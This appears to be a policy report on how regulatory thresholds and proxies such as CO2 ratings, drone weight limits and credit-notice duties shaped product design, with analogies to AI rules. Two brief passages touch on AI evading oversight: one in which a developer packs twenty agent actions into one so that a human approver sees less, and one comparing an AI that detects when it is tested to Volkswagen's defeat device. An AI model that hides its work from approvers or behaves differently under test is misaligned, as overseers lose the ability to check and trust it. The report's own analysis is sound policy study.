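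Kei cars, a Japanese class of very small vehicles, suggest that carmakers don't add weight when it barely lowers the fuel-economy target. From 2009, buyers received about $1,000, or $700 for a kei car, if the model met its new target. Most ordinary cars that qualified had gained both weight and fuel economy. For kei cars, the target barely changed with weight, and most that qualified had improved their fuel economy and become slightly lighter. The comparison isn't perfect, because kei buyers may care more about fuel costs.

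### Can a temporary push have a lasting effect?

A lighter rule may also affect what researchers work on, so its influence could outlast the rule. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models how this could happen with clean and dirty technology.

In one economic model of innovation, researchers improve whichever of two technologies is more profitable to work on. Improving a technology is more profitable when its output sells for a high price, its market is large, and its quality is already high, because each improvement builds on the last. The less advanced technology has the advantage on price. But if the two technologies can easily replace each other, market size and existing quality outweigh that advantage, so research goes to the more advanced technology and its lead grows.

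Suppose the dirty technology has a quality of 100 and the clean one 50, and a year of research improves either by 10%. Without intervention, all the research goes to the dirty one and the clean one stays at 50. If a subsidy moves all the researchers to clean technology, it passes 100 in the eighth year. Soon after that, clean research is more profitable and the government can end the subsidy. If the government waits five years to start, the dirty technology will have reached 161, and clean technology will need 13 years to catch up. The economy grows more slowly in the meantime, because researchers are working on the technology that is behind.

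A favoured category could act like this subsidy, since it raises the profit from one kind of design. Acemoglu and colleagues find that taxing the profits of the dirty technology has the same effect on research. Their best policy also taxes dirty production, because redirecting research does little to reduce present pollution. A single tax used both to redirect research and to cut pollution would usually have to be too high.

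The result depends on how well clean technology can replace dirty technology. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, roughly the percentage by which relative use of an input falls when its relative price rises by 1%. A temporary subsidy works if environmental quality starts high enough and ε is at least 1/(1 − α), where α measures how much production depends on machines. If α is one third, that threshold is 1.5. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, clean growth also keeps increasing demand for dirty products, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, clean and dirty technology are complements, so more of one raises the need for the other, and no research subsidy averts disaster.

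The clean technology also has to replace the dirty one. If research can only make existing machines pollute less, the subsidy must be permanent and slows long-run growth. Finally, progress in one technology must not spill over too freely into the other.

Some evidence suggests that prices influence what research gets done. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study which found that air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after oil prices rose. They also cite a study of US patents from 1970 to 1994 which found that energy prices affected energy-saving inventions. These studies support the first step of the argument. It is harder to show whether research stays redirected after the push ends.

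Temporary lighter rules for passive AI seem unlikely to have a lasting effect. A chatbot and an agent often run on the same underlying model, so research that improves the chatbot also improves the agent, and the chatbot doesn't build up a lead. If a government withdrew the lighter rules, developers would probably go back to agents. Tools that explain the outputs of existing large models would probably need permanent support too, because they resemble research that makes old machines cleaner instead of replacing them.

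Narrow AI has a better chance where it can do the whole job, as AlphaFold can for a biologist. But an agent can also use AlphaFold as a tool. Narrow systems and agents are then complements, so better narrow systems make agents more valuable.

### What this implies for AI rules

A lighter rule has to save a large developer a lot of money to change what it builds. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from an agent and would earn $700 million from a version that only answers questions. It won't give up $300 million a year to avoid a $50 million safety case. Strict liability for the agent could add to the saving, but if the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected liability is $100 million a year, which still isn't enough. The company would switch if its customers barely valued the agent's autonomy. A later section covers what compliance costs AI developers.

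Removing an agent's tools costs a developer very little, and a customer can undo it, as a driver can disable a car's skip shift. Training a narrow model from scratch costs more and is harder to reverse, so a regulator who wants lasting changes has to offer a larger saving. Developers also have to believe that the category will last, because they decide what kind of model to train long before release. If they doubt it, they will make only small, late changes, like a carmaker adjusting a spoiler.

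A rule based only on the computing power used in training would encourage developers to train smaller models and run them for longer on each question. Aguirre's safe harbour limits computing power in both training and use, which makes this harder. Similarly, if a rule gave lighter duties to agents that stop for approval every ten actions, a developer could write one script that does the work of twenty actions and count it as one. The agent would still qualify, but the person approving its work would see less of what it was doing.

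## Did CO2-based car taxes produce cleaner cars?

In the 2000s, many European governments began to tax cars by their rated CO2, the grams per kilometre that a model emits in an official laboratory test. The rating was a proxy for harm to the climate. The taxes produced cars with lower CO2 ratings, largely by moving buyers from petrol to diesel. Diesel cars emit more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which the rating did not cover and which damage people's lungs and help form smog.

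### Why the taxes favoured diesel

A diesel engine gets more work out of a litre of fuel than a petrol engine, but a litre of diesel also contains more carbon, which cancels part of the advantage. Linn (2016), in *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies*, puts the CO2 emissions of a diesel car about 20% below those of an otherwise identical petrol car. At €20 for each gram per kilometre, the rate he uses in a simulation, the tax would be €3,500 on a petrol car rated at 175 grams and €2,800 on the diesel version at 140 grams. Diesel versions cost about 10% more to buy, and the €700 tax difference offsets part of that.

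Diesel engines burn fuel at high pressure with surplus air, conditions in which nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into NOx. Since the early 1990s, petrol cars in Europe have had catalytic converters that remove most of their NOx, but these don't work on NOx in diesel exhaust because it contains spare oxygen. Effective equivalents for diesel cars became common only after the EU tightened its limits in 2014, according to *The impact on passenger car emissions associated with the promotion and demise of diesel fuel* (Wilson, Farren and colleagues, 2023). For most of the 2000s, EU law also let diesel cars emit about three times as much NOx as petrol cars. Diesels exceeded even that limit on the road, while petrol cars stayed close to their test results.

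Linn's algebra shows how the tax and the limits interacted. If s is the diesel share of new cars, then:

average emissions = s × diesel rate + (1 − s) × petrol rate

The formula holds for both pollutants. Suppose half of new cars are diesels and a diesel emits 3 units of NOx to a petrol car's 1. The average is then 2. If ten buyers in a hundred switch from petrol to diesel, the average rises 10%, to 2.2. With the CO2 ratings above, the same switch lowers average CO2 by 2%, from 157.5 grams to 154.

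A buyer who switches to a smaller petrol car instead of a diesel also lowers CO2, but doesn't change average NOx, because the NOx limits are set by fuel. If both fuels had faced the same NOx limit, and cars had met it on the road, the switch to diesel would not have worsened air pollution. The CO2 tax raised NOx only because it favoured diesel cars, and the NOx rules were more lenient towards them.

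### Where the diesel boom came from

In the early 1990s, about 10% of the cars on the road in both Europe and Japan were diesels. According to *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom* (Cames and Helmers, 2013), Japan then phased diesels out, and by 2010 they made up 1.4% of its cars, compared with 35% in Europe. In 2011, 58% of new cars in Europe were diesels. Cames and Helmers estimate that Europe had about 45 million more diesel cars than it would have had if the share had levelled off in the mid-1990s.

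CO2-based car taxes can't have started the diesel boom. Only Britain and the Netherlands had them in 2002, and by 2008, when 14 EU countries had them, diesel was already popular. The boom's other causes predate these taxes.

Most European governments taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, originally to protect road hauliers when few private cars used diesel. In 2002 the European Commission proposed ending the difference for private cars, but the European Parliament rejected the plan. Cheap fuel surely helped diesel, although Linn's data suggest that it doesn't explain why diesel's share differed between countries. The Netherlands had the highest petrol price relative to diesel but one of the lowest diesel shares.

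When the EU's first common standard took effect in 1992, the NOx limits were the same for diesel and petrol cars. From 1996, diesel cars could emit 40% more NOx and unburnt fuel than petrol cars, and later three times as much NOx. Cames and Helmers interpret this as a deliberate favour to diesel. US limits were the same for both fuels.

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The target was voluntary, and the companies expected to meet it mainly with direct-injection engines, which spray fuel straight into the cylinder. Diesel versions were ready first. Daimler began mass-producing one in 1997, and Volkswagen's petrol equivalent followed in 2005. ACEA had also wanted a promise of "no negative measures against diesel-fuelled cars". The final text referred more vaguely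 to the unhampered spread of efficient technology, and the Commission agreed to review the deal if national taxes hindered the technologies carmakers had chosen.

Cames and Helmers think this agreement and the negotiations before it started the boom. Their evidence is mostly that the dates fit, and several other things happened at the same time. They also suspect that oil companies played a part. As natural gas and nuclear power replaced heating oil, these companies had a surplus of it, which refiners can turn into diesel.

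Diesel engines also appealed to drivers because they had become quieter, with more pulling power and better fuel economy, but these improvements were partly a result of the boom. Carmakers put their research into diesel and neglected petrol, which gave diesel the kind of self-reinforcing lead described in the previous section. Cames and Helmers point to a 2009 Volkswagen Passat with a modern turbocharged petrol engine, which emitted 157 grams of CO2 per kilometre, against 152 for the diesel version. They believe that petrol would have closed most of the gap if it had received the same investment.

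### What the tax reforms changed

Norway is a clear example of a CO2-based tax adding to a diesel boom that was already under way. Its registration tax made up about half the price of a new car, and until 2007 it depended on weight, power and engine size. In January 2007 the government replaced engine size with rated CO2. Diesel cars tend to have bigger engines but lower CO2 ratings, so the average gap in tax between a diesel and a petrol car shrank from 56,000 kroner to 32,000. Diesel's share of new cars rose from 48% in 2006 to 74% in 2007.

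That share had already been rising by about ten points a year, so Ciccone (2018), in *Environmental effects of a vehicle tax reform*, needed a comparison. The reform applied to every new car in the country, which left no untaxed group, so she used earlier years. Average rated CO2 fell by 12.55 grams per kilometre between January–September 2006 and April–December 2007, compared with 5.15 grams between the same months of 2004 and 2005, when there was no reform. She estimates the reform's effect as the difference, 7.4 grams. She left out the six months around the tax change because buyers had rushed to register high-emission cars before the new rates applied.

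The same method implies that the reform raised the diesel share by 19 to 21 percentage points, cut the share of cars rated above 180 grams by 12 points, and didn't change the total number of cars sold. This assumes that the trend of 2004 and 2005 would have continued without the reform. Nobody can check that, but the diesel share jumped too sharply in 2007 for a steady trend to explain it.

The switch to diesel may account for nearly all the fall in rated CO2. If 20 of every 100 buyers switch from a 175-gram petrol car to a diesel version rated 20% lower, the average falls by 7 grams. This estimate is rough because some buyers who switched will also have chosen a different size of car.

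Ireland made a similar change in July 2008, when it switched both its purchase tax and its annual tax on cars from engine size to CO2 bands. The purchase tax ran from 14% of the price for the cleanest band to 36% for the dirtiest, and the annual tax from €100 to €2,000. Petrov and Ryan (2019), in *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices*, compared Irish registrations with those in the UK, where carmakers sell similar right-hand-drive models and car taxes barely changed over the period. They estimate that the reform cut the average CO2 rating of new cars by 8 to 11 grams and raised the diesel share by 18 to 29 percentage points, depending on what else they controlled for. Diesels made up about 80% of new cars within a month of the reform.

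The financial crisis also hit in 2008, and Irish car sales more than halved between 2007 and 2010, so the UK is an imperfect comparison. But the crisis doesn't explain why the diesel share jumped in the same month the tax changed. The precision of the CO2 estimate is more doubtful. Petrov and Ryan had only national monthly averages for the ratings, so their margins of error are too narrow.

So many Irish buyers chose cars in the low-tax bands that the policy became expensive for the state. The share of new cars rated at 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre or less rose from 17% in 2007 to about 90% in 2011. Over the same years, revenue from the purchase tax fell by 71%, partly because of the recession. In 2012 the government raised the annual tax on the cleanest cars by up to 54%.

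Linn looked for the effect in data from 2002 to 2010 for nine countries, which accounted for about 93% of new cars in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. He measured how sales shifted between the petrol and diesel versions of the same car, with the same trim, gearbox and number of cylinders, as taxes and fuel prices changed. A simple comparison of countries could mislead, because diesel buyers may also want other features, such as leather seats or a better stereo.

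He then simulated a new tax of €20 per gram. It cut the average CO2 rating by 1.3% and raised the average NOx rate by 3.6%. For NOx, he assumed that every car emits exactly what the limits allow. Since diesels emitted much more than that on the road, the real increase would be larger.

In Linn's comparison, a tax on the carbon in fuel raised NOx by only a tenth as much as a CO2-based purchase tax that achieved the same cut in rated CO2, because buyers responded to fuel prices less by switching fuels and more by choosing a more efficient car of the same kind. A fuel tax also reaches old cars and discourages driving, whereas a buyer who gets a more efficient car because of a purchase tax can then drive more for the same money. The comparison is less certain than Linn's finding that diesel gained, because it came out the other way when he used national averages instead of data on individual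 car models. He prefers the detailed data because they predicted actual sales better. His discussion paper may not have been peer reviewed.

### Did the climate benefit?

Total emissions can rise even when cars' average rated emissions fall. France introduced a bonus for low-CO2 cars and a charge on high-CO2 ones in 2008. According to a study that Ciccone cites, average rated emissions fell by 5%, but the bonus was so generous that sales rose by 13%, and the short-run effect on the environment was negative. In Norway, total CO2 from passenger cars was slightly higher in 2011 than in 2006, because more cars were driving more kilometres.

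*Impact of an emissions-based car tax policy on CO2 emissions* (2022) does find that Ireland's CO2-based car taxes reduced emissions between 2008 and 2018. It compares the emissions of new Irish cars with what they would have been if they had followed the trend in Estonia and Lithuania, the two EU countries that didn't base car taxes on CO2 in this period. By 2018, the average new Irish car emitted 158 grams per kilometre instead of an expected 175. The total reduction over the period was 1.2 million tonnes of CO2, at a cost of €1,500 to €2,220 per tonne.

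In 2018, the Irish state collected about €0.4 billion less in annual car tax than it would have under the old system, and cars emitted 0.25 million tonnes less CO2, which works out at €1,600 per tonne. Drivers kept the €0.4 billion, so this is a cost to the treasury more than to the country. The estimate also rests on two small countries whose car buyers are much poorer. The article gives both 2.8% and 4.4% for how much higher Irish car emissions would have been without the reform, but either is a modest saving.

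The Irish estimate counts only CO2. Diesel cars without a particle filter also emit black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air. Cames and Helmers set this against diesel's CO2 advantage, which averaged 12.8 grams per kilometre for new cars between 1995 and 2003. Until 2005 the EU allowed a diesel car to emit 50 milligrams of particles per kilometre. They took about 61.5% of that to be black carbon, and assumed that a gram of black carbon warms the climate as much as 1,275 grams of CO2 over a century:

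50 mg × 0.615 × 1,275 ≈ 39 g of CO2 per kilometre

Petrol cars also emit a little soot, which reduces the difference to about 38 grams, still three times the CO2 advantage. Cames and Helmers conclude that the diesel boom didn't cool the climate and probably warmed it.

But the warming effect of black carbon is very uncertain. One major assessment puts it at 900 times that of CO2 over a century, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,700. At 900, the warming from soot is about twice diesel's advantage. At 100, soot adds only 3 grams, and diesel comes out ahead. Soot is no longer a deciding factor for newer cars, since nearly all new diesels had particle filters by about 2010.

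Helmers, Leitão and colleagues (2019), in *CO2-equivalent emissions from European passenger vehicles in the years 1995–2015*, replaced the official ratings with 784,124 records of on-road fuel use. By 2015, new cars in Europe emitted on average 42% more CO2 than their ratings. The ratings of diesel cars kept improving, but their real CO2 emissions had hardly fallen since 2001. Buyers were choosing heavier and more powerful diesels, and by 2011 a new diesel emitted about as much CO2 per kilometre as a new petrol car.

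They then modelled emissions, including soot, from all the cars Europeans bought between 1995 and 2015, and compared them with a scenario in which diesel had kept its small market share of the early 1990s. Total emissions differed by only 0.4%. In another scenario, Europeans bought many more petrol hybrids and gas-powered cars, and emissions were 3.4% lower. Japan took roughly that route, and by 2014 hybrids made up 17% of its car sales.

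These results are compatible with a small saving in Ireland. Helmers and colleagues assessed the whole diesel boom from 1995, including millions of early cars without filters, while the Irish reform came late and affected mostly cars with filters. On either account, a tax reform that transformed what people bought did little for the climate. The rating favoured diesel, a technology carmakers already had ready.

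### What the boom did to the air

British officials knew that diesel cars emitted NOx when they tied the company-car tax and the annual tax on all cars to CO2 emissions. Wilson and colleagues write that cutting CO2 took precedence over air quality. The number of new diesel cars rose by 38% from 2001 to 2002. Petrov and Ryan find no immediate jump after the annual tax changed in March 2001, so the company-car tax may have mattered more.

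Wilson and colleagues used roadside emissions measurements to estimate how much NOx British cars would have emitted if the government had not promoted diesel. Their instruments shone infrared and ultraviolet light across a lane of traffic, took 100 readings of each exhaust plume in half a second, and photographed the number plate to identify the vehicle's model and age. They collected 604,435 measurements at 77 British sites between 2012 and 2022.

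The diesel boom added an estimated 721,000 tonnes of NOx over three decades, more than all British sources emitted in 2021. The estimated damage was £5.875 billion, or about £8 per kilogram. These figures cover all the growth in diesel, and the taxes caused only part of that growth.

After the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, British buyers abandoned diesel even faster than they had adopted it. Diesel's share of new cars fell from 48.3% in 2015 to 7.7% in 2022. But this prevented only 41,000 tonnes of NOx emissions, because new diesels by then had exhaust treatment that worked and were much cleaner than those sold when diesel was gaining popularity.

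Norway corrected its tax in 2013 by adding a charge for NOx to the one for CO2, but the diesels bought during the boom were already on the road. NOx from Norwegian diesel cars had more than doubled between 2006 and 2011, from 4,600 to 9,600 tonnes, offsetting nearly all the reduction from cleaner petrol cars. Ireland waited until 2019 to add a 1% surcharge on diesels.

### The Volkswagen fraud

Regulators measured NOx in the laboratory, where a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this test from the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, along with the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During the test, the software ran the car's NOx controls in full. On the road it turned them down, which saved fuel and reduced wear, and some models emitted up to 40 times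 the US limit.

Volkswagen's cheating was discovered partly by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean, because the limits there were stricter, and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. In 2014 the engineers reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

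The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, including roughly 8.5 million in Europe and roughly 480,000 with two-litre engines in the United States. Fines, refunds and legal costs came to more than €30 billion. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra NOx emitted in the United States up to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths. Some of the same researchers later estimated that the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

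Volkswagen cheated on the NOx limits, not on the CO2 ratings that determined the taxes. But the CO2 incentives contributed by helping to create the European demand for diesel. A carmaker that had built its business on diesel had much to lose if NOx controls made its cars more expensive or less fuel-efficient. The incentives don't explain why Volkswagen broke the law when other carmakers with the same incentives did not break it in the same way. In the United States, where Volkswagen sold diesels but few buyers chose them, the strict NOx limit was the more direct pressure.

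Cars could also pollute far more on the road than in the test without illegal software. Two years before the scandal, Cames and Helmers cited measurements by the Commission's research centre showing that recent diesels emitted about four times the NOx limit in real driving. They also cited data showing that road emissions had fallen only from 650 to 560 milligrams per kilometre over about two decades of tightening limits. The laboratory test covered a narrow range of conditions, and carmakers could tune their engines to it. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested poses a similar problem for its regulator.

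The EU had already been preparing road tests, and the scandal probably hastened them. Since 2017, carmakers have had to show that new models limit NOx emissions in ordinary traffic, using portable instruments attached to the exhaust. At first, the rules let diesels emit about twice the laboratory limit. Wilson and colleagues credit these tests with greatly speeding up the adoption of effective NOx controls.

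### When the rating itself is wrong

In April 2016, Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had given Japanese authorities false data for about 625,000 kei cars, most of which it had built for Nissan. The data understated air and rolling resistance, which laboratories simulate when they test cars on rollers, so the cars appeared 5% to 10% more fuel-efficient than they were. A difference of a few per cent could decide whether a model met the fuel-economy target for a tax break.

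Plug-in hybrids can get misleading ratings without fraud. They have a battery that drivers can charge from the mains and a petrol or diesel engine for when it runs out. To produce a single CO2 figure, the official procedure assumes that drivers cover a certain share of their distance on electricity. For example, a car that emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery is rated at 30 grams if the procedure assumes 80% electric driving. If the owner rarely plugs it in and drives 20% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 120 grams.

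Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use. Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, analysed data from 800,000 cars and published its results in October 2025. Plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 3.5 times as much CO2 as their laboratory ratings, and those from 2023 emitted 4.9 times as much. Over the whole period they emitted only 19% less than petrol and diesel cars, whereas the ratings implied 75% less. The group wants Europe to move to fully electric cars, but its data come from the cars' own meters, and the European Commission had published the same ratio of 3.5 for the 2021 models.

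Low CO2 ratings have brought plug-in hybrids tax breaks. Ireland cut the purchase tax on them by up to €2,500, and company-car taxes in several countries reward a low rating even when the driver never charges the battery. The climate benefit depends on how much the owner drives on electricity. In 2025 the EU began to lower the share of electric driving that its test procedure assumes for newly approved models, which raises their official CO2 figures without any change to the cars.

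## What did the 250-gram line do to drone design?

Weight should be harder to cheat on than laboratory CO2 ratings, because a drone weighs the same everywhere, while a car with a low laboratory rating could emit far more on the road. The 250-gram line still led to a dispute over three grams, and Britain has already replaced it with a lower one.

### What owners avoid below 250 grams

In the EU, most hobby flights fall into the "open" category, which needs no permission in advance. The pilot must keep the drone in sight, stay below 120 metres and not drop anything. Manufacturers label new drones with a class from C0 to C4, and the pilot's duties depend on the label. EASA's *Which training I need to fly my drone in the open category*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out these duties:

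| Class | Weight | Flying near people | Training | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | May pass over bystanders, never over crowds | Read the manual | Only with a camera or similar sensor, unless the drone is a toy |
| C1 | Under 900 g | No planned flight over bystanders, never over crowds | Online course and exam | Yes |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 in low-speed mode | Online course and exam, practice, second exam | Yes |
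| C3 and C4 | Under 25 kg | 150 metres from built-up areas | Online course and exam | Yes |

The label also determines what the manufacturer has to build. Under the EU's current product rules for drones (EUR-Lex, 2025), a C1 drone must broadcast its position and its operator's registration number, warn the pilot about restricted airspace, carry a unique serial number and stay under a noise limit. A C0 drone needs none of these features and only has to meet simpler requirements, such as a top speed of no more than 19 metres per second and propellers that limit injuries.

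The EU's rules for drone flights (EUR-Lex, 2025) require owners to register, whatever the drone's weight, if it has a sensor that can capture personal data and is not legally a toy. EASA's *Understanding the ‘open’ category* applies this to the 249-gram DJI Mini. The owner must register and put the number on the drone, but the pilot needs no training certificate. Many people think owners of 249-gram drones don't have to register, and one of EASA's own research summaries lists "no registration" among the simplified rules below 250 grams. Some of the confusion probably comes from the United States, where hobbyists don't have to register if their drones are under the line.

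### Where the number came from

The number comes from the task force that the FAA convened in 2015. Its members started from a rule of thumb that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. They then worked out how heavy a falling drone has to be to reach that energy. A falling object stops accelerating when air resistance balances its weight, and they put this speed at 25 metres per second for a 250-gram drone:

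½ × 0.25 kg × (25 m/s)² ≈ 78 joules

The speed is based on the assumptions that the drone presents an area of 10 by 20 centimetres to the air and has a drag coefficient (a measure of how much a shape resists the air) of 0.3. The members then combined the 30% with further guesses, including one crash every 100 flight hours over a dense city where a fifth of the people are outdoors. They estimated less than one death per 20 million flight hours, about a thousandth of the rate they gave for general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

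Some task force members thought 250 grams was too strict because it would make people register toys, while others wanted no exemption at all. The task force agreed on the number only for registration, but within a year it was in EASA's draft rules for drone flights.

Two DJI employees, Stockwell and Schulman (2016), criticized the calculation in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* and argued that the limit was about ten times too low. DJI had a commercial interest in a higher limit, but parts of their argument are easy to check. The calculation used a drag coefficient of 0.3, which is about that of a sports car, and a drone with four arms and propellers is much less streamlined. With a coefficient of 1, a falling 250-gram drone has only about 25 joules of kinetic energy, and a drone of the same size would have to weigh 450 grams to reach 80 joules.

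Stockwell and Schulman also traced the curve behind the 30% figure through four earlier reports to a 1968 study of casualties in a nuclear war, which assumed that hospitals would no longer exist and that a tenth of people with superficial wounds would die. The curve also fits badly with police experience. It predicts that a bean-bag round, which carries about 160 joules, kills 80% of the people it hits, but a US Department of Justice review of such weapons found 8 deaths and 782 injuries. This comparison overstates Stockwell and Schulman's case, because the 30% figure is for blows to the head and police rounds presumably hit people all over the body.

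EU law supports them on the main point. A drone can qualify for C1 if it would transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head or if it weighs less than 900 grams. So 80 joules corresponds to 250 grams in the American calculation and 900 grams in the European rules, partly because the Americans assumed that all of a drone's energy goes into the person it hits.

### What weight leaves out

EASA calls its mass limits "a proxy of energy", but energy also depends on speed. A 250-gram racing drone flying at 40 metres per second has 200 joules of kinetic energy, yet an American hobbyist doesn't have to register it. The EU limits the speed of C0 drones, which keeps a 250-gram drone to about 45 joules in level flight. It also requires owners to register any drone that can deliver more than 80 joules, whatever its weight.

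The EU also covers two other gaps with separate rules. A drone of any weight can cut people with its propellers, so C0 has a rule about blades. Weight is irrelevant to privacy, so there is a rule about cameras too. Neither rule deals with a pilot who deliberately flies near a runway.

The largest factor the 250-gram line leaves out is where and how people fly. The task force's formula multiplies the chance that a strike kills by the rate of crashes, the density of people below, the area the drone hits and the share of people outdoors. When Stockwell and Schulman assigned plausible low and high values to each factor, the chance that a strike kills varied by a factor of 100, while the other factors together varied by a factor of a billion. The extremes range from an experienced pilot flying over an empty park to a novice flying over a packed beach.

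### Designing to the line

Since the Mavic Mini, DJI has released more models in its Mini and Neo lines that are officially under 250 grams. This is bunching, like that of carmakers at the US fuel economy thresholds. DJI's bunching matters because the company makes 26 of the 66 drones with EU class labels, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site.

DJI fitted the Japanese version of the Mavic Mini with a smaller battery, which presumably shortened flights. This brought the drone down to 199 grams, just under the 200 grams at which Japan's aviation law began to apply. DroneXL reports that a DJI representative confirmed this was to stay under the cutoff.

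A 249-gram drone also has no room for added weight. The task force defined weight to include anything the drone carries, so an American owner who fits propeller guards would put it over the limit and have to register, even though the guards make the drone less likely to cut someone.

### The 253-gram drone

DJI declared a weight of 249.9 grams for the Mini 5 Pro, but owners and reviewers typically measured 252 or 253. European pilots worried that the drone no longer belonged in C0, until an EASA engineer, Natale Di Rubbo, settled the question in an email to the site Quadricottero News. DroneXL, which published the reply, explains that the technical standard behind the class labels sets two conditions. The manufacturer must declare a weight under 250 grams, and the heaviest approved configuration may exceed the declared weight by no more than 3%. The Mini 5 Pro can therefore weigh up to about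 257 grams.

The tolerance applies only to drones that manufacturers certify for a class, so a 252-gram drone built at home is over the limit even though DJI's 253-gram drone is treated as under it.

Some tolerance is reasonable because units vary in manufacturing, but if they varied at random around 249.9 grams, about half would weigh less. When most weigh two or three grams more, the declared figure no longer describes the typical drone, and another manufacturer could presumably aim for 255 and declare 249.9. Two or three extra grams hardly affect safety, since they add less than 3% to the energy of a fall.

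### The move to 100 grams

On 1 January 2026 the UK's Civil Aviation Authority lowered its threshold from 250 grams to 100. DroneXL estimates that this brought half a million British pilots into the system, including people who had bought small drones partly to avoid the online theory test it requires.

In February 2026, the European Commission announced a similar plan, proposing registration and identification for all drones above 100 grams. The announcement came after reported drone sightings in late 2025 closed Munich airport twice in two days, and Copenhagen and Oslo airports for hours. DroneXL (2026) reported that the Commission hoped to have the package ready for approval by the third quarter of 2026. An official said the focus was on "making sure that every drone can be linked to a particular operator" (GPS Daily, *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats*).

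EASA then drafted detailed amendments, NPA 2026-103, and discussed them with the industry. Pilots of camera drones between 100 and 250 grams would have to take an online theory course. Every drone above 100 grams would have to broadcast its identity, and its software would block take-off until the owner entered a valid registration number. The first changes could take effect in mid-2028, with the full system in place no earlier than 2031.

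Most of these owners already have to register because their drones have cameras. The course and the broadcasts would be new, and they would remove most of what made 249 grams attractive. DJI would then have to cut another 150 grams or sell the Mini as an ordinary regulated drone, after spending years designing to a limit that no longer mattered. Developers who design AI systems around a regulatory threshold run the same risk.

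The reason for the line has changed as well. By the task force's method, a falling 100-gram drone of the same size would have about 13 joules of kinetic energy, so the old argument about deaths can't justify the new threshold. The line is now meant to identify pilots, but weight is a poor guide to which pilots need identifying, since a 90-gram drone can also alarm an airport. DroneXL's editor, who opposes the change, argues that hostile operators won't register and that many of the 2025 sightings were misidentified planes and stars. Those are good reasons not to expect registration to stop sabotage, but they are weaker against the blocked take-off, which would catch careless owners who hadn't registered.

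### Were the lighter drones safer?

In any single collision, a lighter drone is almost certainly safer. Allowing for drag, a falling 249-gram drone hits with about 25 joules, and a person's head would absorb only part of that. *Standard Test Method for Assessing the Safety of Small Unmanned Aircraft Impacts*, an industry standard, lets some drones below 73 joules skip the rigorous versions of its injury tests. Low weight also reduces the damage from collisions with aircraft, a risk that the task force had no data on. EASA (2023) found that impact energy is the main factor in how badly a consumer drone damages a crewed aircraft, and urged manufacturers to keep weight down. The agency's summary of its research finds no hazard to large aircraft and business jets, and treats this as consistent with simpler rules below 250 grams, but the finding does not cover helicopters or light aircraft.

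But the category also changed how people fly. Suppose a buyer chooses a 249-gram drone instead of an 800-gram one, and this cuts the chance that a strike kills from 3% to 1%. The benefit disappears if the lighter drone spends three times as long over people, which EU law permits, or if an untrained pilot crashes it three times as often. Stockwell and Schulman argue that pilots' mistakes probably cause most crashes, which weakens the case for exempting pilots from training and for drones like the Mavic Mini that lack obstacle detection.

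There were also few deaths to prevent. According to Stockwell and Schulman, nobody had reported a death from a collision with a popular small drone by late 2016, after an estimated tens of millions of flight hours. Any benefit since then has probably come from fewer cuts, bruises and concussions. Some buyers of a 249-gram drone would otherwise have bought a heavier one, so their switch probably reduced harm. Others would have bought nothing, and their flights added a small risk. Regulators would need injury counts by drone weight and hours flown to tell which effect was larger, and the task force chose 250 grams without them.

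## Did the duty to give reasons push lenders toward explainable credit models?

Unlike the 250-gram line, which gave lighter duties to one kind of drone, US credit law doesn't favour any kind of model. A lender that refuses an applicant must give its main reasons however it reached the decision. But it's much easier to get reasons from a simple model than from a complex one, so in practice the duty favours simple models, even though no statute defines them as a category. US lenders relied on simple models for decades, although for much of that time these were also the only practical technology. Since machine learning made complex models practical, many large lenders have moved to them and use extra software to produce the reasons.

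### The notice and its legal status

The duty comes from two 1970s statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and from Regulation B, which implements the first. A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, and a similar notice when it offers worse terms because of something in the applicant's credit report. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, explain that these notices are meant to prevent discrimination, let people correct errors in their credit reports and teach them to manage their money. The notice must state the specific main reasons, normally no more than four, such as "length of employment," one of the sample reasons in Regulation B. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its minimum standard, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the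 applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, issued two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders owe specific and accurate reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. A footnote added that lenders must validate any explanation method that only approximates the model. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender using AI could not pick a reason from the regulator's sample form if that reason didn't accurately describe why it had refused the applicant.

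The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports the agency's position as being that it should reissue even lawful guidance only where this would reduce compliance burdens. The duty to give reasons survives because it comes from the statutes and Regulation B, but the official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse has been withdrawn.

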